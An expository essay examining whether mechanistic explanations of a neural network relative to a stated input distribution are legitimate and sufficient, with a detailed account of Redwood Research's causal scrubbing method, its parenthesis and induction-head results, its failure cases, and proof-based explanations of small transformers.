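# Do explanations of a neural network relative to an input distribution suffice for interpretability?

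## The argument and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts and how they work together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey, gives the field's aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling the behaviour of AI systems. Researchers usually run the network on a chosen set of inputs, find the parts that affect its output there, and set the rest aside. If a part of a network never matters on the inputs under study, may an explanation ignore it? And if it may, is such an explanation enough for the purposes people have in mind?

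Suppose a mechanic rides along in a car during a dry summer of commuting, then writes an account of how the car gets its owner to work. The anti-lock brakes never activate, so the account leaves them out. Everything in it is correct, and replacing the anti-lock unit with an empty box would not have changed any of the trips. But whether it tells the owner enough depends on whether the car will ever be driven on ice.

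### Networks, inputs and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the network is in use. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, which vary with the input. A language model, for instance, takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

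A loss is a score for how badly a network does, averaged over a set of inputs. For a language model, it is high when the model gives little probability to the token that comes next. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss.

An input distribution, D, is the set of inputs on which researchers study a network, together with their probabilities. D might be ordinary web text or sentences of one grammatical pattern. An off-distribution input is one that D does not produce, or produces so rarely that no sample contains it. An adversarial input is one that a person or an automatic search has chosen to make the network behave badly.

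A mechanistic explanation describes what the internal parts of a network compute and how they produce its output. It often takes the form of a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that researchers say carries out one task. Researchers find circuits mainly by ablation, which means removing or replacing some of the network's weights or activations to see whether its output changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect inputs that represent the behaviour, identify the components that are necessary or sufficient to maintain performance on them, and discard the rest. They then check the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the network computes, as measured by a stated test.

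The result is sensitive to the choice of inputs. According to *Certified Circuits*, adding, removing or substituting a few examples with the same meaning can change the circuit unpredictably. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment that held the task fixed and varied only how common the input tokens were in the training text. The discovery methods returned circuits with different structures that implemented the same computation. So a claim about "the circuit for this task" is incomplete unless it specifies the D used to find the circuit.

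### The loss as a surface

A network's weights are stored in matrices, but they can also be written as one long list. In an interview with Filan (2025) for the podcast AXRP, the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey described the whole network as a single point in a space with one dimension for each weight. If the loss at each point is treated as a height, the heights form a surface over the space, and training moves the network downhill on it. With two weights, this surface would look like an ordinary landscape, and the picture is still helpful for real networks, which have millions or billions of weights.

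A flat direction is a way of changing the weights that leaves a specified loss on D unchanged, or nearly so. There are many such directions at the point where training stops. Moving in one usually means changing many weights together, in fixed proportions, so a flat direction is seldom a single component that someone could switch off.

Some of this flatness does not depend on D. If a signal passes through two weights in a row, doubling one and halving the other gives the same result for every possible input. Leaving this freedom to rescale out of an explanation should be uncontroversial.

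The contested cases are directions that are flat only because of what D contains. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe how these arise in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a certain combination of activations in some layer never varies on the training data. The weights that respond to that combination can then take any value without changing the output on that data. But they would affect the output on an input from elsewhere that changed the combination. Similarly, the anti-lock unit makes no difference over a summer of dry roads but a good deal of difference on ice.

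Connections that have almost no effect on the model's behaviour on the data are common in at least one small trained model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson rewrote a one-layer language model of about 2.9 million weights as roughly 331 million "virtual weights", each giving the direct effect of one readable part of the model on another. Among the direct connections from the token "IN" to possible next tokens, the largest increases the model's score for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths reliably outweigh this connection, so it hardly affects the model's predictions.

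Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, the usual unit for a language model's loss. The model's final training loss was about 3.33. A virtual weight is a product of the model's real weights, so deleting one does not correspond to any edit of the original network. The pruning also left tens of millions of virtual weights, too many for a person to read.

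### The premises

A distribution-relative explanation is a mechanistic explanation that is meant to hold only for a network's behaviour on a stated input distribution D. The argument for relying on such explanations has four premises and two conclusions.

1. An explanation is of a behaviour on a stated distribution.
2. A direction that is flat on that distribution makes no difference to that behaviour.
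3. An explanation may omit what makes no difference to what it explains.

Hence the **legitimacy claim**: an explanation relative to D may leave out weight directions that are flat on D.

4. A distribution that someone can state covers the inputs that matter, or offers a way to reach them.

Hence the **sufficiency claim**: distribution-relative explanations are all that the uses of interpretability require.

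The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Premises 1 to 3 each have published support, mostly from people writing for other purposes, but none of the works discussed here defends all four premises together.

Premise 1 fits much existing practice. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the parts, interactions and organisation that give rise to a phenomenon, so there must be a phenomenon to explain. In interpretability, the phenomenon is often performance on some data. Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2022) say so explicitly in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The phenomenon they explain is an average over a dataset, and their method tests an explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

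The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* recasts several well-known results in these terms. One is the indirect-object circuit, which accounts for how a small language model completes a certain kind of sentence with the right name. The appendix treats the circuit as an explanation of why the model gets low loss on an artificial distribution of such sentences. Sharkey similarly told Filan that one method for splitting a network's weights into components should learn only as many components as it needs to explain what the network does on the given data distribution. These examples show that much of the field's work can take the form premise 1 gives it, but not that all of it must.

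Premise 2, that a flat direction makes no difference to the behaviour, holds only if "behaviour" means the same thing as in premise 1. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* counts one thing as a direct cause of another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second with everything else held fixed. By this definition, a direction that does not change the network's output on D is not a cause of that output, but it may well be a cause of the network's output across all possible inputs.

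The choice of loss also matters, because a change to the weights can alter the network's behaviour, making some answers better and others worse, without changing the average loss. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring flatness with what they call behavioural loss, the average difference between the outputs of the altered and original networks on D, which in their case is the training dataset.

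General views about explanation support premise 3, that an explanation may omit what makes no difference. *Mechanistic?* (2024) holds that explanation requires distillation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out that a complete mathematical description of a language model is available in principle but would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. An explanation therefore has to leave something out, and the obvious thing to omit is whatever makes no difference.

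*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), a companion to the work of Bushnaq and colleagues, turns this into a procedure. It removes directions that play no part in the computation, which it calls degenerate, on the grounds that they are superfluous structure and hinder interpretation. The procedure gave sparse, readable results on toy models but, by Bushnaq and colleagues' own account, was much less useful on large language models. The weaker result is disappointing evidence about how much omitting these directions helps, but it does not show that omitting them was improper. Omitting them also does not deny that they exist, just as the mechanic's account does not imply that the car has no anti-lock brakes.

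### From legitimacy to sufficiency

Someone can consistently accept the legitimacy claim and reject the sufficiency claim. The mechanic's account may be perfectly good, but an owner who is moving to Norway still needs to know about the brakes.

Different evidence counts against the sufficiency claim and the legitimacy claim. If an explanation of behaviour on D fails on an input outside D, and someone needed to know about that input, the failure counts against the sufficiency claim. It doesn't count against the legitimacy claim, because the explanation was only meant to cover D. A critic of the legitimacy claim has to find a fault on D itself, such as an omitted direction that alters the outputs there, or give a reason to doubt that explanations are of behaviour on a distribution at all.

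Verdicts about safety are also relative to D. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* observed that the same weights might be safe on one distribution of problems and unsafe on another. If so, an analyst can't judge safety from the weights without also making some claim about the inputs. This supports premise 1. It also shows how much the argument depends on premise 4, since a finding of safety on D is useful only to the extent that D matches the inputs the network will receive.

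Neither of the two works closest to the legitimacy claim defends premise 4. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they treat as free might affect the network's outputs off the training data. They reply that developers often train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes weights that do nothing on the training data towards zero, so those weights would have little effect on unfamiliar inputs. This is a reason to expect some omitted directions to be harmless off the training data too, but this tendency falls far short of showing that an explanation on D is sufficient. Redwood Research hopes that improved versions of its method might help to judge whether a network will fail in ways that ordinary sampling would miss.

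The closest thing to a defence of premise 4 comes from Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Networks often represent more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, which creates connections, called interference weights, that do not help the network and sometimes harm it. Olah, Turner and Conerly think it "quite likely" that work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, can ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than the others. They add that the idea "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they are not fully convinced of it. They also say that whether to care about interference weights may depend on the goal, and they mention a hypothesis that such weights are one cause of adversarial examples. Premise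 4 is far broader than this tentative judgement about one class of weights and one purpose.

Premise 4 is harder to defend when explanations are used for safety, because the failures that worry people most may occur only on inputs that are very rare or outside the training distribution, and a sample from D would not show them. Attackers also deliberately choose inputs that cause failures, and may do so by exploiting overlaps between features that look like noise on D. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial changes to an input exploit interference between features (*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

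Premise 4 refers to reaching inputs as well as covering them, so its defender need not claim that D contains every input of interest. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) discusses one way to reach other inputs, called mechanistic anomaly detection. This method starts with an explanation of why a network does well on a clean distribution, then checks whether the network is doing well on each new input for the same reason. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) takes up the same idea, and warns that conclusions about a network on one distribution may not apply to another. With this method, an explanation relative to D would not have to predict what the network does on a strange input, as long as it let someone recognise the input as strange.

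## How causal scrubbing ties an explanation to a dataset

Premise 1, that an explanation is of a behaviour on a stated distribution, is a practical requirement in causal scrubbing, because nobody can run the test without a dataset. Redwood Research published the method in December 2022 to replace various improvised checks. Until then, people had usually judged an explanation by studying it and the network in depth and then forming an opinion. Redwood wanted a procedure that would take a precisely stated explanation and return a number.

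### Stating a hypothesis

The behaviour under study has to be an average score over inputs drawn from D. Let *f*(*x*) be the score for an input *x*, such as the network's loss on *x*. The behaviour is then the expectation E[*f*(*x*)] over D. An example is "This network gets low loss on these sentences".

A hypothesis about how the network produces that average has three parts:

- *G* is the network's own computation, drawn as a graph. Each node is a step, and the arrows show which steps feed into which. Researchers may redraw the graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new version gives the same *f* on every possible input.
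- *I*, the interpretation, is a simpler graph whose nodes compute things that people can name, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- *c* is a map from *I* into *G*. It pairs each node of *I* with a node of *G*, and each arrow with an arrow. Any part of *G* without a partner is unimportant to the behaviour, according to the hypothesis.

The map pairs nodes of *I* with nodes of *G*, but it doesn't specify which activations stand for which values, for example that 2.7 stands for "yes". The test therefore can't check whether an activation has the right value. It checks the weaker condition that if two inputs give the same value at a node of *I*, their activations at the matching node of *G* are interchangeable. Inputs that share a value at a node of *I* form an equivalence class.

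### Running the test

Redwood illustrates the method with a network that takes three numbers as input. The correct answer is "true" if the first or the second number is greater than 3. Steps A, B and C feed into an output step. The hypothesis is that A tests whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and the output step returns "true" if either number passes. Under this hypothesis, step C and the third number don't affect the output.

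The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3. If the hypothesis is right, running the network on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation from (8, 0, 4) would not change the answer. C's activation could come from any input without changing the answer either.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis allows. It works backwards from the output:

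1. Draw a reference input from D, say (5, 6, 7). The network never runs on this input, which contributes only its correct answer, "true".
2. Under the hypothesis, the output step reports "true" here. Draw another input for which it should also report "true", say (2, 9, 1).
3. On (2, 9, 1), A's test should fail and B's should succeed. For A, draw an input whose first number is not greater than 3, such as (0, 8, 4). For B, draw one whose second number is greater than 3, such as (1, 7, 2). For C, draw anything.
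4. Within A, keep the first number, 0, and take the other two numbers from a random input, since they have no role in A under the hypothesis. Treat B in the same way, keeping its second number.
5. Run the network on this patchwork and score the output against the correct answer for the reference input.

The scrubbed expectation is the average score over many repetitions. It should be close to the ordinary expectation E[*f*(*x*)] if the hypothesis is accurate. Larger graphs need more draws, because every path from input to output gets its own copy of the input. Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about a real network combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

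Redwood reports the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

100 × (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

A score of 100 per cent means the scrubbed network does as well as the original, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline, which is usually the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. The score can exceed 100 or fall below 0. Redwood warns that it means little as a fraction, but it is convenient for comparing hypotheses about the same network on the same data.

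### Greater than 3, or odd?

Suppose that the first number in D is always 0, 2, 5 or 7. The values greater than 3 are 5 and 7, which are also the odd ones. A second researcher could propose that A tests whether the first number is odd. The two hypotheses sort the inputs in D into the same classes, so they allow the same replacements, have the same scrubbed expectation, and either both pass or both fail.

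If the first number is 4 and the second is 3 or less, a network that tests for "greater than 3" answers "true", and a network that tests for oddness answers "false". No experiment on D could have shown which kind of network this was. Redwood lists the general problem as a limitation of causal scrubbing, which can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated on the dataset and gives little warning when they are highly correlated.

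Both hypotheses are right about everything that happens on D, so their equal scores don't undermine the legitimacy claim. But the hypotheses make opposite predictions about what the network will do with a 4, and the scores give no way to choose between them, which is a serious problem for the sufficiency claim.

Adding a few 4s to D would break the tie in principle. The oddness hypothesis puts 4 in a class with 0 and 2, so scrubbing would sometimes exchange its activations with theirs and cause an error. But if odd and even first numbers are equally common and a 4 turns up once in 10,000 inputs, A would receive the wrong kind of activation in about two runs out of 10,000. Redwood's experiments on a network that checks parentheses used 2,000 runs each, and an experiment of that size would probably contain no faulty exchanges.

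### Where the dataset enters

The choice of D affects the calculation at four points.

- The quantity explained is an average over D. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the same work, give the example of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern which appeared earlier in the text. These parts respond to exact repetitions and also to loose ones, in which the tokens are only similar. The choice of dataset determines which of these behaviours an explanation has to cover.
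- All the replacement activations come from inputs in D. Redwood proves that the input drawn for each node of the interpretation, considered on its own, follows the distribution D exactly. An activation that no input in D produces therefore never enters the test.
- The equivalence classes contain only inputs from D. This is why "odd" and "greater than 3" could coincide.
- The baseline comes from D as well. Shuffling the answers does more or less damage depending on how common each answer is and how confident the network is on those inputs.

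*G* must match the network on every possible input, not just those in D, but this requirement restricts only how researchers may redraw the network. It doesn't guarantee that the interpretation is true outside D, or that the explanation is mechanistic, since the redrawn graph can be a giant lookup table.

Redwood tests proposed algorithms by exchanging activations. This kind of test is also central to causal abstraction, the framework that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers as a theoretical foundation for the field.

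### Why Redwood resamples

Researchers often test whether a part of a network matters by setting its activation to zero or to its average over D. Redwood prefers resampling ablation, which replaces the activation with its value on another input drawn at random from D.

When researchers say an activation "doesn't matter", they usually mean that it carries no information about the current input that the behaviour needs. The network may still depend on the activation staying within its usual range, and replacing almost any activation with an enormous number would wreck the output. Resampling tests this claim because it removes the information about the current input while keeping the activation's usual range and variety.

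Replacing a part's activation with zero or its average may give it a value that it never takes on D. The experiment then tests how the network responds to an unfamiliar activation rather than how it normally works on D. Redwood's appendix describes a hypothetical model that normally relies on two modules, M1 and M2. During training, dropout sometimes switched M2 off, so the model learned to fall back on a third module, M3. Zeroing M2 triggers this fallback, so performance barely changes and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 instead gives the model a normal-looking signal from another input, and the resulting drop in performance shows that the model does rely on M2.

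Resampling keeps the network on distribution only in a limited sense. Each activation comes from an input drawn from D, but the combination may be one that no single input would produce. Redwood accepts this, and its algorithm makes the combination as random as possible while keeping the inputs to each node of the interpretation in their usual relation to one another. If the network fails on such an artificial combination, Redwood still counts the failure against the hypothesis, because the hypothesis implied that the combination would do no harm.

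A commenter on Redwood's post asked whether researchers could also do the opposite test, making replacements that ought to change the model's behaviour and checking that it does change. The reply was that something like this might be a good idea, but that it could take the model far off distribution. The test might then reject a hypothesis that correctly explained how the model worked on distribution.

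This is a fair defence of an explanation meant only for D, and it amounts to the legitimacy claim applied to testing. But a test that stays within D can't expose a hypothesis that is wrong only outside it. Chan and colleagues recommend judging an interpretation by whether it helps researchers predict out-of-distribution behaviour or produce adversarial examples, as well as by its score. Other researchers have since tested circuits on inputs outside the data used to build them. This extra work would be hard to justify if an explanation relative to D were all that anyone needed.

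### Results on parentheses

Redwood first applied the method to a small network that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In a balanced string, the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match, and no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The network has three layers, each with two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the string. The researchers had already worked out by hand what they thought the network was doing.

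They tested three claims. Claim 1 is that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the counts match and that the string begins with an opening parenthesis, and the third checks the nesting. Claim 2 specifies where the first two heads get their information, and claim 3 describes how the third head checks the nesting at each position.

| What the loss measures | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
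|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Scrubbed, claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Scrubbed, claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Scrubbed, all three claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements and its errors accumulate. Redwood concluded that its account was "subtly incorrect in several ways".

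The researchers later added a note that makes the 72 per cent look worse. Only 26 per cent of the strings in the dataset are balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 per cent probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, less than half the loss of the network scrubbed under all three claims. On Redwood's scale, this constant guess would recover about 87 per cent of the loss, a higher share than two of the three hypotheses recovered.

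The figure of 72 per cent depends on the choice of baseline. The original network is extremely confident, so pairing its outputs with shuffled answers produces very large losses, and almost anything looks good by comparison. Redwood chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the network makes the guesses it does, and an uninformed observer would have no idea how those guesses relate to the inputs. The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network is as confident as the original, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, and they expected that recalibrating its outputs would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. The network's accuracy gives this some support, at 82 per cent compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced".

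The choice of D also made the task easier. The network's training data included some tricky strings, originally designed to fool other models, but the researchers used only randomly generated strings in the scrubbing experiments. The network struggled on the tricky strings, and successes are easier to explain than failures. The researchers acknowledged that its predictions on more difficult examples might need a subtly different explanation. Leaving those strings out was legitimate because the researchers stated their dataset, but the scores provide no evidence about the inputs on which the network was least reliable.

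### Results on induction

The second application was to induction heads in a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer. If a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to what followed the earlier "Durs" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* builds D from passages of web text whose last token is on a chosen list. The list contains tokens after which copying an earlier continuation tends to predict the next token better than simple statistics about pairs of tokens. For the baseline, which differs from the one in the parenthesis experiments, the researchers ran the induction heads on an unrelated passage and the rest of the model on the correct one. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase, so they are not comparable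 with those for the parenthesis network.

An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and copies values from the positions whose keys match. In the standard account of induction, the queries and values come directly from the tokens, while the keys come from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. Testing these claims separately recovered 51 per cent of the loss for queries, 90 per cent for values and 79 per cent for keys, but testing them together recovered 35 per cent.

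The researchers then added pathways to the hypothesis. Including the average effect of all the first-layer heads brought the score to 62 per cent, and letting the induction heads match on the last three tokens raised it to 76 per cent. Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, and adding a simple approximation of their output raised the score to 86 per cent. A less specific version had reached 91 per cent, but the researchers preferred the one with more definite claims. They then accounted for cases where the previous-token head attends elsewhere, which raised the score from 86 to 89 per cent.

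This is good evidence that the simple account of induction was incomplete for this model, even on inputs chosen to suit it. It also shows the method working as intended, since the researchers responded to each low score by looking for a missing pathway. But the scores depend on the chosen list of tokens. When the researchers ran the same experiments on all tokens, with the same hypothesis and model, the percentage of loss recovered went down.

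### False hypotheses that pass

In the parenthesis experiments, the researchers made a mistake similar to confusing "odd" with "greater than 3". They first supposed that two of the heads checked only whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses matched. Together with the claim about the third head, this hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of the loss. They then changed the feature to "the counts match and the string begins with an opening parenthesis", and the score rose to 93 per cent. The two features usually agree on random strings, and the researchers observed that nobody would have known from the first result alone that the hypothesis needed correcting. They could correct it because D contained enough strings on which the features differ.

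Sometimes D contains too few suitable inputs to run a test. A hypothesis might imply that any two texts are interchangeable if they have the same first name at three particular positions and the same last name at three others. The web probably contains only one such text, so there is nothing to exchange it with. Redwood notes that this problem would disappear if researchers could generate inputs with the required properties instead of searching for them. Generating inputs would also help with the number 4, but only if someone thought to ask for such an input, and it would change the distribution under test.

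Other false hypotheses pass because ignoring part of a network can make it perform better. Many networks contain a rule of thumb and another part that suppresses it where it doesn't apply. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an induction head adds 10 to the score for the right token, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and the rest of the network adds 3, for a total of 10. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head also gives 10, so it appears to explain everything even though it misses two mechanisms that cancel out.

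They don't expect this when D is the network's training distribution, because training tends to remove parts that only do harm. The danger arises when researchers narrow D to inputs on which the rule of thumb always works, because the inhibiting head does nothing useful on those inputs. Narrow datasets that make a circuit easy to find can therefore also hide the parts that inhibit it.

Redwood's appendix has a more extreme case, in which a network is asked to guess the last bit of a scrambled number that it can't unscramble. A correct guess earns 2 points in easy rounds and 10 in hard ones, while a wrong guess loses 1 point in easy rounds and 20 in hard ones. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The best policy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points per round.

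Suppose a false hypothesis says that the network makes its usual guess in easy rounds and gives the correct answer in every hard one. To scrub a hard round, the method draws an input that should produce the same answer under the hypothesis. Half the time it draws an easy round in which the network's guess matches the correct bit for the original number. The scrubbed network therefore earns 10 points in half of the hard rounds, and its average rises to about 2.6. An improvement that large wouldn't fool anyone on its own, but a smaller one could offset a loss elsewhere and bring a bad hypothesis close to 100 per cent.

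Researchers outside Redwood confirmed that this kind of cancellation can happen. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on artificial graphs with known workings. The method identified correct hypotheses accurately and measured how wrong others were, but it didn't reject every false one. Some passed because scrubbing improved the output on certain inputs and worsened it on others, leaving the average unchanged. The risk was greatest when the original graph already had a fairly high loss.

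An obvious remedy, proposed by a commenter on Redwood's appendix, is to compare the scrubbed and original outputs input by input, which would be closer to the behavioural loss that Bushnaq and colleagues use. Redwood had considered comparing the full distributions of scores but preferred the average, because matching the full distributions would require explaining the network's noise too. Even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation. The reply to the commenter added that matching outputs wouldn't rule out cancellation within a single input. If a network computes sin(*x*) + sin(*x*) − sin(*x*), a hypothesis that includes only one sine term gets every output right but misses the two terms that cancel.

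That reply is correct, but there is still a reason to compare outputs one at a time. Someone who relies on an explanation usually wants to know what a network does with particular inputs, and an average can stay the same while many individual outputs change.

### An adversary, and what it could add

Redwood proposes catching false hypotheses by having an adversary look for details that would change the score if added. If it finds any, the original hypothesis left out something that mattered. In the induction head example, the adversary could add the inhibiting head. The predicted total would drop from 10 to 7, and the researcher would have to look for the missing 3.

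Redwood joins two hypotheses into one that permits a replacement only if both originals permit it. The procedure is incomplete because the adversary may want to redraw the network as a graph of a different shape, and Redwood had no general way to join hypotheses about incompatible graphs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose ideas inspired much of this work, had tried for some time to solve essentially the same problem without success.

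A working version would be valuable on D, but it wouldn't separate "odd" from "greater than 3". Both hypotheses permit the same replacements on the original four values, so joining them has no effect. An adversary that draws its evidence from D has the same limitation as the test it is meant to improve.

Redwood hopes that improved versions of causal scrubbing could help with failures that ordinary sampling would miss. One use would be relaxed adversarial training, a proposal to train a network against internal signs that it would behave badly, without first finding an input on which it does. This requires an automatic way to assess arguments about such failures, but no human would need to understand the arguments. The published method would need substantial improvement, because it scores a hypothesis by an average over D, and a failure that never occurs on D contributes nothing to that average.

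### Later doubts about the scores

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, came to doubt the scores even as measures of understanding on D. In a comment on Redwood's post some months later, he wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95 per cent basically correct. But the hypotheses he had in mind scored more like 20 or 50 per cent, and he couldn't tell whether such explanations were mostly right, missing only minor factors, or too incomplete to help make AI systems safe.

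He proposed to judge explanations by whether people could use them for tasks such as constructing adversarial examples or telling which of two mechanisms a model is using. Researchers would use the causal scrubbing score as a target while searching for explanations, and judge whether the search was worthwhile by their success at such tasks. The first task directly tests the sufficiency claim, because an explanation built on D would have to help find inputs that D may not contain.

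In a later review, Shlegeris called the metric the most reasonable one proposed "by a pretty large margin". He said the work's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which had helped persuade Redwood to stop working on it. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, or that interpretability research would do so. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had been used with reasonable success on many very small models, and that a published explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

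## Whether every mechanistic explanation depends on an input distribution

Causal scrubbing needs a dataset, but it is only one way to test an explanation. Premise 1 is the broader claim that every explanation explains a behaviour on a stated distribution. This is too strong as worded, because some mechanistic explanations don't depend on a stated distribution. Most of these exceptions concern very small networks or properties that all networks of a certain design share.

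### Three ways to depend on a distribution

An explanation can depend on an input distribution in any of these ways:

- It can be limited to a set of inputs, and imply nothing about any others.
- It can describe an average, in which common inputs count for more than rare ones. Such a claim can become false if the same inputs occur in different proportions.
- It can rest on experiments that use sampled data, such as swapping in activations from other inputs in D.

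The three ways in which causal scrubbing depends on D don't always occur together. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe an explanation that is limited to a single input but involves no average and no swaps. It is a complete record of the network's calculations on that input, and it proves that the network gives a certain output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

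Testing a claim on sampled data doesn't limit the claim to that data, either. Someone who hangs ten different weights on a spring and concludes that it stretches in proportion to the weight is making a claim about other weights too. The ten measurements are evidence for this claim, though they may be poor evidence about much heavier weights.

### An identity that needs no data

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position in a text by a value matrix, V. It then takes a weighted sum of the results and multiplies that by an output matrix, O. For any vector *h*, (*h*V)O equals *h*(VO), so V and O affect the head's output only through their product. The two matrices can therefore change without changing the output if their product stays the same, just as doubling one weight and halving the next leaves the product of the weights unchanged.

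Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write out the complete formula for a small one-layer transformer (transformers are the design behind most language models). The value and output matrices, V and O, appear in the formula only as a product. This follows from algebra alone, so apart from rounding errors it holds for ordinary text, random noise and adversarial inputs.

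The identity explains why two networks with different matrices can behave identically. But it also holds for networks with random weights, so it doesn't explain what a particular network has learned. A defender of premise 1 can fairly restrict the premise to explanations of learned behaviour.

Even the narrower premise has exceptions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by attending most to the largest number and copying it. The order of the numbers has little effect, so a 64 by 64 table closely approximates the attention score for every pair of numbers. Anyone can calculate this table from the weights without running the model on data. On average, the score rises by about 1.24 when the number receiving attention increases by one, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the one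 below it.

The table covers every number the models can receive. But in a network with many layers, the inputs to the later layers depend on the whole text, so no table of this size could cover them.

### Domains small enough to check

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113 (it returns the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). Both numbers lie between 0 and 112, so there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and could test it on all the others.

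The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For each of five frequencies *w*, all whole-number multiples of 2π/113, it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for every candidate answer *c*. This equals 1 when *c* is the right answer, but at any one frequency, some wrong answers get about 0.998. The network adds up the cosines for all five frequencies, and a wrong answer that gets close to 1 at one frequency generally gets a much lower value at others.

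A formula made of these five waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing those scores with the formula's lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other frequencies slightly improved it.

This explanation covers every pair of numbers in the task, but the figure of 95 per cent is an average in which every pair counts equally. An explanation can therefore cover every input and still describe an average.

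But checking a network on every input doesn't explain how it works. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues didn't explain how one of the network's layers does its part of the calculation. Other researchers later tried every input to a related network, but the description they obtained was no shorter than what it described. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) also notes that trying every input gives a model's exact accuracy without a mechanistic explanation.

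Trying every input also becomes impossible very quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens.

### Proofs of performance

A proof can cover a whole domain without running the network on every input. The task that Gross and colleagues chose has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, each a sequence of four numbers. The most direct proof of a model's accuracy runs the model on all of them. A shorter proof relies on the output coming from a few separate paths through the model, and on the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

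| Proof strategy | Accuracy proved (average of 151 models) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 99.92% | about 141 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the mechanistic explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

*Evaluating Explanations* treats such proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. A more faithful explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

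Where an explanation leaves part of the model unexplained, the proof uses whichever values for that part would harm performance most. Causal scrubbing would instead use values from randomly drawn inputs. Using worst-case values removes the dependence on a sample, but unexplained errors that are small in practice can then grow from one component to the next. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to short proofs, and some of their strategies guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero. Such weak guarantees are a practical reason to study averages over D, even for people who would prefer a guarantee.

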